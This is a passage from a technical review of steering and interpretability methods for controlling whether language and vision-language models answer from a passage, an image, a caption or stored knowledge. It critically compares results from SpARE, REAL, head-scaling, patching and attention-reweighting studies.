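To steer towards memory, SpARE works out two amounts for each prompt:

- removed from each passage feature = min(current value, passage-group average)
- added to each memory feature = max(memory-group average − current value, 0)

Suppose a passage feature averages 3 in the passage group but has a value of 1 on the current prompt. SpARE removes 1, since there is no more to take away. If a memory feature averages 2.5 in the memory group and now stands at 0.5, SpARE adds 2. It multiplies these amounts by the features' directions and applies the difference to the original activation:

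h′ = h + α(added features − removed features)

Steering towards the passage swaps the two sets. The edit applies at the last token of the prompt, in four middle layers of Llama 3 (13 to 16) and six layers of Gemma-2-9B.

SpARE uses the autoencoder only to calculate the change to the activation, because it loses information that the model needs. When Zhao and colleagues changed the feature values and let the decoder rebuild the whole activation, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

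They tested the method on NQ-Swap, which Li and colleagues also used for JuICE, and on Macnoise, another question-answering dataset with false passages. The table averages their results over Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly match the wanted source's answer. "Solved examples" means the examples in the prompt demonstrate which source to use.

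| Method | NQ-Swap, to memory | NQ-Swap, to passage | Macnoise, to memory | Macnoise, to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25 | 43 | 19 | 64 |
| Vector addition | 32 | 49 | 28 | 67 |
| Contrastive decoding | 35 | 61 | 31 | 71 |
| Solved examples | 40 | 69 | 28 | 49 |
| SpARE | 45 | 74 | 34 | 89 |

SpARE has the best average in every column. It also beats contrastive decoding on NQ-Swap in all three models, whereas JuICE did not beat it on average in its own tests. But SpARE's advantage over solved examples on NQ-Swap is modest, and in Gemma-2-9B it is only one point when steering towards memory.

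Control towards memory remains weak. Even with SpARE, fewer than half of the answers match the stored one. For Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap, SpARE succeeds 48% of the time when steering towards memory and 78% when steering towards the passage, so pair accuracy must lie between about 25% and 48%. Minder and colleagues reached 73% in a closely related model, but on different questions, so the gap doesn't show that a learned direction is better than a set of features.

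Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of SpARE separately. Adding the wanted features without removing the unwanted ones did worse than no edit. Applying the same edit to every prompt, regardless of its current feature values, had almost no effect. Removing features without adding any reduced both kinds of answer to zero. They took this as a sign that SpARE removes the features behind the original behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some of these features help the model produce any answer at all, which would make them less specific to the choice of source than the method assumes.

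SpARE also needs an autoencoder for each layer it edits. Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama 2, which took about 300 hours per layer on a high-end graphics processor. They tested the method only on short answers and leave open whether it works for long answers or questions that need several steps.

### Which layers to edit

SpARE works best in the middle layers, where a linear probe is also most accurate at detecting conflicts between the passage and stored knowledge. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REAL* that linear probes are a poor way to choose where to intervene, because the relevant information may not be encoded linearly.

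REAL uses a different kind of autoencoder, trained on each layer, that compresses the layer's activation into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list. Training pushes examples of opposite behaviour towards different codes. Two small networks then learn which sequences are typical of each behaviour. An example's score is its log-probability under one network minus its log-probability under the other. The layer's score is the chance that a random example of the wanted behaviour scores higher than a random example of the unwanted one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

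In Llama3-8B, the layers with scores above 88% were 5, 11, 12 and 13 to 16. Zhan and colleagues applied SpARE's edit to this wider set instead of layers 13 to 16 alone:

| Dataset and direction | SpARE's layers | REAL's layers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, to memory | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| NQ-Swap, to passage | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Macnoise, to memory | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Macnoise, to passage | 92.2% | 92.8% |

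The gains are small, between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, while the reported spread between runs is 0.5 to 1.6 points. REAL also edits seven layers where SpARE edits four, so the extra layers might have helped even if Zhan and colleagues had picked them less carefully. They made a fairer comparison for other behaviours, such as a model's willingness to accept correction, where steering the five highest-ranked layers had stronger and more consistent effects than steering the five lowest-ranked.

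For source conflicts, the methods mostly select similar layers. Minder and colleagues used patching to identify layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and both SpARE and REAL include layers 13 to 16 of the closely related Llama3-8B. Layer 5 is the exception, and its inclusion suggests that information relevant to the choice of source appears well before the middle of the model.

### Is copying easier to produce than recall?

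SpARE raised the use of passages more than the use of memory on both datasets. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) study this difference directly in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. They state in the subtitle that copying is easier to induce than recall, but their highest success rates are for recall.

They build their steering vector from pairs of sentences that contain the same false answer. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence says that Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Americas. The irrelevant sentence says that Americas has become a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones, based on 7,642 data points from 27 kinds of relation:

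v = average(irrelevant) − average(relevant)

Adding v should make the model treat a false claim as irrelevant to the question, and subtracting v should make it treat an unrelated sentence as evidence. Farahani and colleagues test whether adding v leads to recall using prompts with an authoritative false sentence, which the unedited models nearly always follow. To test whether subtracting v leads to copying, they replace that sentence with a vague one that the unedited models usually ignore, such as a note that official logs include an entry for the false answer.

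The table shows the best results across all layers, with the edit applied to the tokens of the false answer and the question placed before the passage. The edit strength is 30 for recall and −3 for copying. PopQA and EntityQuestions are sets of factual questions.

| Model | PopQA, recall | PopQA, copying | EntityQuestions, recall | EntityQuestions, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% | 53% | 38% |
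| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% | 74% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% | 36% | 17% |

(These are the peaks in the paper's figure. Its text gives 42% rather than 53% for Gemma2-2B's recall on EntityQuestions, and 54% rather than 46% for T5Gemma-2B's copying on PopQA. Neither difference changes which direction scores higher.)

Steering toward recall succeeds more often than steering toward copying in all six comparisons, so copying is "easier" only in what the edit requires. Copying needs a tenth of the strength and barely affects perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is as ordinary text. In Gemma2-2B, it also works when the edit is applied to the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token. Recall sharply raises perplexity and works only at the false answer. Farahani and colleagues describe a strength of 30 as part of a stable range, but only in comparison with 100, at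 which the text becomes incoherent.

The tenfold difference in strength is uncertain. Farahani and colleagues tried only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so recall might have worked at 5 or 10. The success rates aren't directly comparable either. For recall, the model has to give a true answer to a question it could already answer, since the researchers kept only such questions. For copying, it has to take a word from a sentence that doesn't address the question, and sometimes the word is of the wrong type, such as a city offered as a continent. Copying is the stranger task, which may explain why its success rate peaks lower.

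The prompt may also partly explain why recall takes more force. It instructs the models to copy the exact answer from the context if it is there, and to use their own knowledge only if the answer is absent or unclear. An edit towards recall therefore has to counteract this instruction as well as the false sentence. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have shaped their results. Recall is not harder to produce with every method, however, since PH3's average gain was slightly larger towards memory than towards the passage.

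Their analysis of attention in Gemma2-2B shows that the recall edit, by changing the tokens of the false answer, makes later layers attend less to that answer and more to the subject of the question. The true answer then overtakes the false one. The edit makes one word in the passage harder to use, a narrower effect than changing a general preference for stored knowledge.

Editing the last token can restore recall, although Farahani and colleagues conclude that this is too late because the model has already accepted the passage by then. Minder and colleagues edit only the last token and get both answers right for 73% of questions in an instruct model without fine-tuning, and SpARE also raises recall from that position. These two studies use models several times larger and derive their edits by contrasting following the passage with following memory, while Farahani and colleagues contrast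 relevant and irrelevant sentences. The failure they report may therefore come from their vector or their smaller models rather than from the position.

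## Scaling attention heads to choose between an image and its caption

The studies described so far steered text-only models. Hua and colleagues looked for attention heads that similarly control whether a vision-language model reports what is in an image or what its caption says. They paired images from five datasets with mismatched captions. The model has to name the main object in images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC, and the main colour of a bird in images from CUB-Color, which makes the CUB-Color mismatches subtler.

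Each prompt contains the image, the caption, a question about one of them, and five possible answers, which always include the image's class and the caption's class. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a model that always answered with the caption's class would get every caption question right and every image question wrong.

### Which source each model favours

Hua and colleagues tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They also gave each model the image alone and the caption alone to see how well it could read each source.

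Almost every model lost accuracy on almost every dataset when the image and caption disagreed. Most wrong answers gave the class from the source the model wasn't asked about, so the models were mixing up the sources rather than failing to recognize the object. When the image and caption agreed, accuracy was usually higher than with one source alone.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favour the image and lose far more accuracy on caption questions than on image questions. LLaVA-1.5 favours the caption on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color. Qwen2.5-VL is fairly balanced on three datasets, but on the two CIFAR datasets it answers only about a third of the image questions correctly.

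These results qualify the finding of *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models and concluded that they have "blind faith in text". Its tasks were all about the image, so trusting the image too much could not count as an error. Hua and colleagues also asked about captions, which exposed a bias toward the image.

A model's preference also depends on the data, so calling a model "text-biased" means little without naming the dataset. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, gave models conflicting pictures and texts without saying which to follow. Qwen2.5-VL gave the picture's answer 7% of the time for drawings of coloured shapes and 51% for photos with short captions. LLaVA-OneVision did so 98% of the time for the shapes, but only 33% for photos with a paragraph of misleading text.

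Low image quality may partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL relies on the captions of CIFAR pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, although Hua and colleagues did not test this. When Pan and colleagues blurred the photos shown to Qwen3-VL, its accuracy with the photo alone fell from 85% to 65%. When a conflicting text was also present, the share of answers that followed the photo fell much more, from 47% to 3%.

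### Three explanations for the errors

Hua and colleagues considered three reasons why a model might report the wrong source:

1. It fails to encode what each source contains.
2. It fails to detect that the sources disagree.
3. Its activations represent one source more prominently than the other, whatever the question asks.

The linear probes succeeded in the late layers, which is evidence against the first two explanations. On Pascal VOC, the probes for the two classes were accurate in every layer after the early ones, while the probe for agreement became accurate only in later layers. This order suggests that the model identifies the two classes before it compares them.

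A probe could also score well by memorizing which classes appeared together in its training data. To check this, Hua and colleagues trained the agreement probe on two thirds of the classes and tested it on the rest. In the middle layers, it did as well on new classes as on familiar ones, and slightly worse towards the final layers. In the early layers, it failed on pairs that combined a familiar class with a new one. The middle layers therefore provide the best evidence that these models represent disagreement in general.

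Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in LLaVA-OneVision in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*. A linear probe could detect the conflict in the middle layers, and detecting the conflict and resolving it were associated with different attention patterns.

### Measuring which source is more prominent

To test the third explanation, Hua and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar activations without using labels. They set the number of groups to the number of classes in the dataset and checked whether the groups matched the pictures' classes or the captions' classes.

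They scored the match with V-Measure, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines two quantities:

- homogeneity = 1 − H(class | group) / H(class), which is 1 when each group contains only one class
- completeness = 1 − H(group | class) / H(group), which is 1 when all members of a class are in the same group

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(class | group) is the uncertainty about an item's class that remains once its group is known. V-Measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

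V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

For example, a dataset might contain two photos of dogs and two of buses, with one photo of each kind captioned "cat" and the other captioned "car". If K-means puts the dogs in one group and the buses in another, V-Measure is 1 for the pictures and 0 for the captions. If it groups the items by caption instead, the scores are reversed.

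Hua and colleagues then calculated a gap:

gap = V-Measure for the target source − V-Measure for the other source

Qwen2.5-VL answered image questions correctly 92% of the time on Pascal VOC, where the gap was 0.57, and 31% of the time on CIFAR-100, where the gap was −0.28. Its activations on CIFAR-100 were grouped by caption even when the question was about the image, while on Pascal VOC the grouping changed with the question. Across all models and datasets and both kinds of question, the gap in the last layer had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

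This correlation is less informative than it looks because the gap may partly be another measurement of the answer. The model turns the last layer's activations into its answer, so prompts about to get the answer "cat" should already have similar activations there. Hua and colleagues also see the bias in the middle layers, which is better evidence because it comes before the answer, but it still doesn't show that the grouping causes the answer.

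### Scaling one head at a time

To get causal evidence, Hua and colleagues edited the heads directly, building on Yu and colleagues' experiments with capital cities. They made 200 prompts from 100 mismatched pairs in Pascal VOC, asking once about the image and once about the caption in each pair. They then multiplied the output of each head in Qwen2.5-VL at the last token, one head at a time, by a factor α, using every whole number from −10 to 10. They chose this model because it did well on most datasets, so they could test whether an edit would help it on CIFAR.

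An invented example shows how scaling can change an answer. A photo shows a dog, its caption says "cat", and the question is about the photo. Without the head under study, the logits are 11 for "dog" and 13 for "cat". The head adds 0.3 to "dog" and nothing to "cat", so

lead of "dog" over "cat" = −2 + 0.3α

- α = 1 (no edit): the lead is −1.7, and the model answers "cat".
- α = 10: the lead is +1, and the model answers "dog".
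- α = −10: the lead is −5, and the model answers "cat" by a wider margin.

The answer changes once α exceeds about 6.7. If "dog" had started 4 points behind instead of 2, scaling the same head by α = 10 would not have changed the answer. A single fixed factor can therefore correct some answers in a dataset and leave others wrong.

In a real model, the effect of scaling need not follow a straight line, because later layers may strengthen or cancel it.

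### Router heads and promotion heads

The two kinds of head can be told apart only when the question changes. Suppose the question is now about the caption, and the rest of the model puts "cat" ahead of "dog" by 1 point. The table shows what three invented heads would do at α = 10. Each contribution is the amount a head adds to the lead of "dog" over "cat" before scaling.

| Head | Contribution, image question | Contribution, caption question | Answer to image question | Answer to caption question |
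|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | +0.3 | −0.3 | dog (right) | cat (right) |
| Image promotion | +0.3 | +0.3 | dog (right) | dog (wrong) |
| Caption promotion | −0.3 | −0.3 | cat (wrong) | cat (right) |

A router head's contribution depends on the question, so amplifying it should improve both image-based and caption-based answers. A promotion head boosts the same source whatever the question, so whoever uses it has to know in advance which source the answer should come from.

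Hua and colleagues classified the real heads by how accuracy changed with α. A head counts as a router head if accuracy rises with α on both kinds of question, and as a promotion head if it rises on one kind and falls on the other. They allowed small reversals because many curves were noisy. They also required that a drop in answers from one source be matched by a rise in answers from the other, which excludes heads whose scaling only garbles the output.

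In Qwen2.5-VL, lowering α for the router heads tends to make the choice between the two sources random, whereas a large negative α would make the invented head push every answer towards the wrong source.

For the transfer tests, Hua and colleagues picked heads by a different standard, intervenability, which is how far scaling a head can raise accuracy above the unedited model's. For example, a head in layer 12 shows the image promotion pattern very clearly, but they used one in layer 19 that improved accuracy more. The transfer results therefore come from heads picked because they worked especially well on Pascal VOC.

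### Results on the other datasets

The router head they chose is L11H14, meaning head 14 in layer 11. The image promotion head is L19H26, and the caption promotion head is L13H26. Hua and colleagues found all three on Pascal VOC and then multiplied their outputs by 10 on every dataset, one head at a time. These are the percentages of image questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly:

| Dataset | Unedited | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
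|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (heads found here) | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |

And these are the percentages for caption questions:

| Dataset | Unedited | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (heads found here) | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
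| CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet100 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| CUB-Color | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

The promotion heads transfer well. In all five datasets, the image head raises accuracy on image questions and lowers it on caption questions, and the caption head does the reverse. The losses are often much larger than the gains. On Pascal VOC, the image head raises accuracy by 4.6 points on image questions and lowers it by 31.0 points on caption questions. This comparison is slightly unfair, because accuracy on image questions was already 91.7% and could rise by at most 8.3 points.

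The router head avoids most of this damage. Averaged over image and caption questions on the four new datasets, it raises accuracy from 71.9% to 74.3%, while each promotion head lowers it. But the improvement comes from the image questions, where accuracy rises by about 6 points on average. On caption questions, accuracy falls by about 1 point on average, and the router head helps only on ImageNet100.

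Even after the gain on CIFAR-10, Qwen2.5-VL answers more than half of the image questions there incorrectly. On image questions, the router head removes 42% of the errors on Pascal VOC, 26% on ImageNet100, 15% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CUB-Color.

Hua and colleagues attribute the losses on CIFAR captions to accuracy that was already above 98%, which is a reasonable explanation for losses of under a point. They suggest that the 4.9-point loss on CUB-Color captions may come from the model's difficulty recognizing the birds' colours from pictures alone, but that doesn't explain why the model got worse at repeating a colour stated in the caption. L11H14 may instead act partly as a mild image promotion head outside Pascal VOC. It achieves at least three quarters of the image head's gain on both CIFAR datasets, with a much smaller loss of caption accuracy.

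The edits also changed the V-Measure gap. On CIFAR-10 image questions, scaling the router head raised the gap from −0.19 to −0.03. It stayed negative, so the captions were still slightly more prominent than the pictures. On CUB-Color caption questions, the gap rose by 0.05 even though accuracy fell, so a source's prominence doesn't fully determine the answer.

### How far the paper's claim holds

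The abstract describes router heads that researchers can manipulate or transfer "to improve performance across datasets and modalities". "Modalities" here means the picture and the caption, so the claim is that the same head helps with questions about either. Among the four new datasets, this holds only for ImageNet100. The paper does not test audio or other kinds of input, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not test pictures that contradict stored knowledge, which Lietzow and colleagues study.

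The datasets are also similar to each other. All five use the same prompt format, with five options and a short answer, and four ask for the class of an object. The transfer is therefore to new pictures and labels rather than to a new kind of task.

The head results cover only Qwen2.5-VL. The appendix gives the time needed to search for heads in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, but not which heads the searches found or whether scaling them worked. It ranks the top five heads of each type but doesn't compare them with randomly chosen heads, which matters because Kadir and Sonntag were able to redirect answers with random heads. The promotion heads' effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since they have the expected sign in all 20 comparisons. The router head's effects on captions are small and mixed, so a control would be more useful there. The paper's public record shows only the original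 version from July 2025.

### Later experiments with groups of heads

In the closest follow-up, *Instruction Anchor* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues told the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, to follow either the picture or a conflicting text, and measured how much each head pushed the answer towards the requested source. They measured and edited the heads at the tokens of the instruction rather than at the last token. Setting the top 40 heads (about 5% of the total) to zero made the model fail on about 60% of the text-following prompts it had got right. Amplifying the top 30 heads corrected up to about 60% of the prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing or amplifying random heads had much less effect.

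These results confirm that heads in Qwen2.5-VL affect which source its answers follow, but they are weak evidence for router heads. Only five heads were among the top 40 for both instructions, and zeroing those five alone changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also amplified the text-following heads only when the instruction was to follow the text, and the picture-following heads only when it was to follow the picture, so this test can't distinguish router heads from promotion heads.

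Zhang and colleagues' results also raise doubts about editing only the last token. When they stopped the answer tokens from attending directly to the requested source, the model still mostly followed the instruction, but performance dropped sharply when they stopped the instruction tokens from attending to that source. In the later layers, the logits at the instruction tokens favoured the answer the model went on to give in over 95% of cases. Much of the choice may therefore happen before the last token. L11H14 can still influence the answer from there, but a search at the last token could miss heads that act earlier.

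Large factors are also risky. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of their group of heads by 18, the model almost never followed the instruction. Hua and colleagues scaled a single head by 10, so the two factors are not directly comparable, but a larger one might not have fixed the remaining CIFAR errors.

### Redirecting attention instead of scaling it

Pan and colleagues got much larger effects by changing what the heads attend to. They ran each prompt with both conflicting sources, with only the picture, and with only the text. They then patched each head's output from each single-source run into the run with both. A head scored highly if the patch from the picture-only run moved the answer towards the picture and the patch from the text-only run moved it towards the text. They chose 30 heads per model using just 10 examples.

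To steer the model, they changed these heads' attention scores before the softmax:

- for tokens of the wanted source: new score = old score + αc
- for tokens of the other source: new score = old score − αc

Here c is the head's importance, close to 1 for the most important head, and α is 30. Because the softmax uses exponentials, the edit multiplies the ratio of the most important head's attention on the wanted source to its attention on the other source by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. The most important edited heads therefore give almost no attention to the other source. Pan and colleagues describe the edit as preserving access to both sources, which is true of the unedited heads but not of these.

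The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that match the wanted source. "Instruction" is the unedited model with a prompt that specifies which source to use.

| Dataset | Picture: unedited | Picture: instruction | Picture: steered | Text: unedited | Text: instruction | Text: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC² (heads chosen here) | 33 | 49 | 60 | 55 | 69 | 81 |
| MMCD (coloured shapes) | 7 | 44 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
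| CLASH (short captions) | 51 | 55 | 78 | 45 | 69 | 98 |
| CorrelationQA (riddles) | 22 | 30 | 39 | 47 | 45 | 53 |

Steering works better than the instruction on every dataset, in both directions, and the same heads work on three datasets not used to select them. The weakest results are on CorrelationQA, where a text describes one thing (such as a giraffe), the picture shows another (such as a zebra), and the question is "What is it?" The heads are not routers in Hua and colleagues' sense, because the researcher, rather than the prompt, determines which source they attend to.

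Groups of heads may work better partly because influence on the answer is spread across many heads. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. In five models, they found some heads that push the answer towards the premise and others that push against it. The five strongest heads pushing towards the premise supplied, on average, only 14% of the total effect in that direction. Setting a larger group of these heads to zero reduced the share of answers that accepted the false premise from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 69% to 43% in InternVL3-8B.

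MLP blocks can also affect which source a model follows, and a search that scales only attention heads would miss them. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the output of MLP blocks in the layers where the model settles on an answer changed 73% of the answers in which Qwen2.5-VL had followed the text, but only 23% of such answers from LLaVA-v1.6.

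## Attention heads that decide between an image and stored knowledge

When an image contradicts a vision-language model's stored knowledge, one of the two answers has to come from the model's weights, whereas both are in the prompt when an image contradicts its caption. For example, a model shown a blue strawberry can read "blue" from the image, but it has to recall "red".

For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues built a dataset of such pictures called Visual CounterFact. They collected photos of 575 objects that have a typical colour and changed each object's hue but not its shading or texture. They chose each false colour from the five that a vision-language model rated least likely for that object. Another 877 pictures show two objects at the wrong relative size, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

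With the recoloured pictures, three models with about 7 billion parameters correctly answered 82% to 84% of questions like "What color is this strawberry?" but only 38% to 47% of questions like "What color are most strawberries?". When the picture showed the usual colour, they answered 84% to 87% of the second kind correctly. Lietzow and colleagues found the same pattern in five models, using "here" and "usually" to distinguish the two kinds of question. Accuracy on the "usually" questions was 92% to 96% with normal pictures and 18% to 56% with recoloured ones. The typical error in these tests is to give the colour in the picture when the question asks for the usual colour.

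### Steering vectors made from two questions

Golovanevsky and colleagues make a steering vector from the two questions. They show the model each altered picture twice, once with "this" and once with "most", and record the activation h at the last text token. For each layer, they calculate

v_image = average of (h_this − h_most)

v_memory = average of (h_most − h_this)

They then add one of the vectors to the last token's activation in several consecutive layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-Next. The picture is the same in both runs, so the average should mostly capture the effect of changing the question, not details specific to strawberries or elephants. The vector therefore can't supply the word "red" itself and has to make the rest of the model retrieve it.

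The two vectors have the same length and point in opposite directions, so any difference in how well they work must come from the model, the test examples or the layers, which the researchers chose separately for each direction. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to the intended source.

| Model | Colour, to image | Colour, to memory | Size, to image | Size, to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
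| LLaVA-Next | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Steering towards the image works better than steering towards memory in all six comparisons. On colour questions, it succeeds 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.4% for steering towards memory.

These percentages cover only inputs that the model originally got wrong, so the two directions are tested on different examples. If errors are counted separately for each question, each model gave about 100 wrong answers to "this" questions and more than 300 to "most" questions. Many of the errors on "this" questions were disagreements about shade, such as gold instead of orange, rather than answers from memory. The vectors are averages over the dataset's own pictures, and the paper describes no separate test set. The gap between the directions is large, but the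 figures above 90% probably overstate how well the method would work on new pictures.

The vectors also change where the model attends. In LLaVA-Next, steering towards the image on colour questions raised the share of attention on the image by up to 40 percentage points, compared with 13 points from changing "most" to "this" in the question. But attention alone doesn't explain why steering works better in one direction than the other. In Qwen2-VL, steering towards memory moved attention slightly more than steering towards the image (25 points against 22), yet it changed far fewer answers.

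### Reweighting attention in two groups of heads

In their study of images, Ortu and colleagues edit the attention weights directly. Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, builds on WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence and two sets of endings, one that fits common sense and one that fits the picture. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT assigns "moon" a probability of 78%. When the picture is added, "moon" drops to 17% and "sun" becomes the most likely next word, at 26%.

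To find these heads, the researchers multiply each head's output at the last token by the model's final matrix, as Yu and colleagues did with capital cities. They count how often each head favours the common-sense word over the picture's word. They keep the 20 heads that most consistently favour the common-sense word (memory heads) and the 20 that most consistently favour the picture's word (image heads). In LLaVA-NeXT, which has 1,024 heads, the image heads give 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the memory heads and 22% for the average head.

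The edit multiplies the image heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ and the memory heads' attention to the text by 1 + λ, both at the last token. A positive λ favours memory and a negative λ favours the image. The table gives the resulting multipliers.

| λ | Image heads' attention to the image | Memory heads' attention to the text |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | × 4 | × −2 |
| 0 | × 1 (no edit) | × 1 (no edit) |
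| 1 | × 0 | × 2 |
| 3 | × −2 | × 4 |

At λ = 1, the image heads take nothing from the image, and at λ = 3, they subtract twice what they would normally add. Ordinary attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the stronger settings put the heads in a state that no real prompt can produce.

Ortu and colleagues measure factual accuracy, the share of examples in which the common-sense word has a higher logit than the picture's word. With λ between −3 and 3, they could raise accuracy in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74%, or lower it to 16%. In Gemma3, accuracy rose to 83%, though the paper gives the starting point as 18% in one place and 24% in another. The same edit to 100 randomly chosen heads had no substantial effect.

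Factual accuracy compares only two words, so it can rise even if the model would choose neither. In LLaVA-NeXT, the common-sense word had an average rank of 3 among possible next words before the edit and 31 at λ = 3. The edit often put "moon" ahead of "sun" without making "moon" the likely next word, although a few very poor rankings could account for the worse average. Captions at λ = 3 were still coherent but differed from the originals. At λ = 10, they broke down into repeated fragments.

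The researchers also checked whether the models need the image heads for seeing in general. They set these heads' attention to the image to zero and asked whether various objects were present in ordinary photos. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3, but fell to 50% when they removed the image. This is good evidence that the models can see the image without these heads. However, zeroing this attention corresponds to only half of the edit at λ = 1, so the test doesn't show that the full edit at λ = 3 is harmless.

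### Patching and removing heads

Lietzow and colleagues look for heads by patching rather than by reading their outputs. They run the same image of a blue strawberry through the model twice, once with the "here" question and once with the "usually" question, and copy one head's output at the last token from one run into the other. They calculate the restoration score from the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue".

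The flip rate is the share of examples in which the model's top answer changes:

flip rate = examples with a changed top answer / all examples tested

Patching the same head in either direction can give the same restoration score but flip the answer in only one. In an invented example, the lead of red over blue is +2 with the "usually" question and −6 with the "here" question. A patch from the "here" run lowers the lead in the "usually" run from +2 to −2. The restoration score is (−2 − 2) / (−6 − 2) = 0.5, and the answer flips from red to blue. A patch in the other direction with the same score raises the lead from −6 to −2, and the answer stays blue. Flip rates therefore depend on how far ahead each answer was before the patch.

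Every head gets two average restoration scores, one for each direction of patching. Principal component analysis finds the line along which these pairs of scores vary most and gives each head a single position on it. The researchers select the heads more than two standard deviations from the centre, which are 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads depending on the model.

This percentage combines two groups of heads. Patching a "promoting" head in either direction moves the answer towards the donor run's answer, and patching a "suppressing" head moves it away. Despite their name, the promoting heads resemble the router heads in the image-caption experiments more than the promotion heads, because their contribution depends on the question. They make up only 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads.

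The main result comes from removing the promoting heads by setting their outputs at the last token to zero. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that switched to the other source.

| Model | Promoting heads | Examples | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
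| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly answer "blue" to both questions. Removing the suppressing heads flipped at most 19% of the "usually" answers.

The number of heads that matter varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head flips 59% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, no single head flips more than 9%, and 85.5% of the answers that the whole group flips don't change when any one head is removed.

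The heads also work differently across models. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they attend more to the text when the question contains "usually" and more to the image when it contains "here". In PaliGemma, they attend heavily to the image with either question but extract different information from it. Moving attention from image to text, as Ortu and colleagues do, imitates what the first two models already do but may not suit PaliGemma.

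Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, removing the promoting MLP blocks flipped 74% of the "usually" answers, almost as many as removing the heads did. The effect was much weaker in the other models. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks amplify stored knowledge after the heads have selected it.

### Why steering towards the image is easier

The removal results suggest an explanation for the uneven success of steering vectors. When the question says "usually", the model answers "red" rather than "blue" only because a small set of heads promotes "red". An edit towards the image succeeds if it disrupts those heads, since the model answers "blue" without them. An edit towards memory has to do the heads' normal job of promoting the right colour for each object strongly enough to override the image.

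Patching one head at a time supports this. Copying a promoting head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped between 27% and 74% of answers to the picture's colour, while the reverse patch flipped at most 2.6% to the remembered colour. Patching a single promoting head can therefore stop the model from answering from memory, but almost never makes it do so. Lietzow and colleagues cite these numbers as evidence that the heads are sufficient to restore answers from memory, but by their own definitions the high rates are for restoring answers from the image.

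Part of the gap could come from unequal leads, as in the invented example. These models get the "usually" question wrong most of the time when the picture is recoloured, so when they do answer from memory, the lead may be small, and almost any damage would then flip the answer. Unequal leads can't be the whole explanation, because restoration scores adjust for the size of the lead and are also uneven. When the researchers patched the entire residual stream at the last token, patches towards the image flipped half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patches towards memory.

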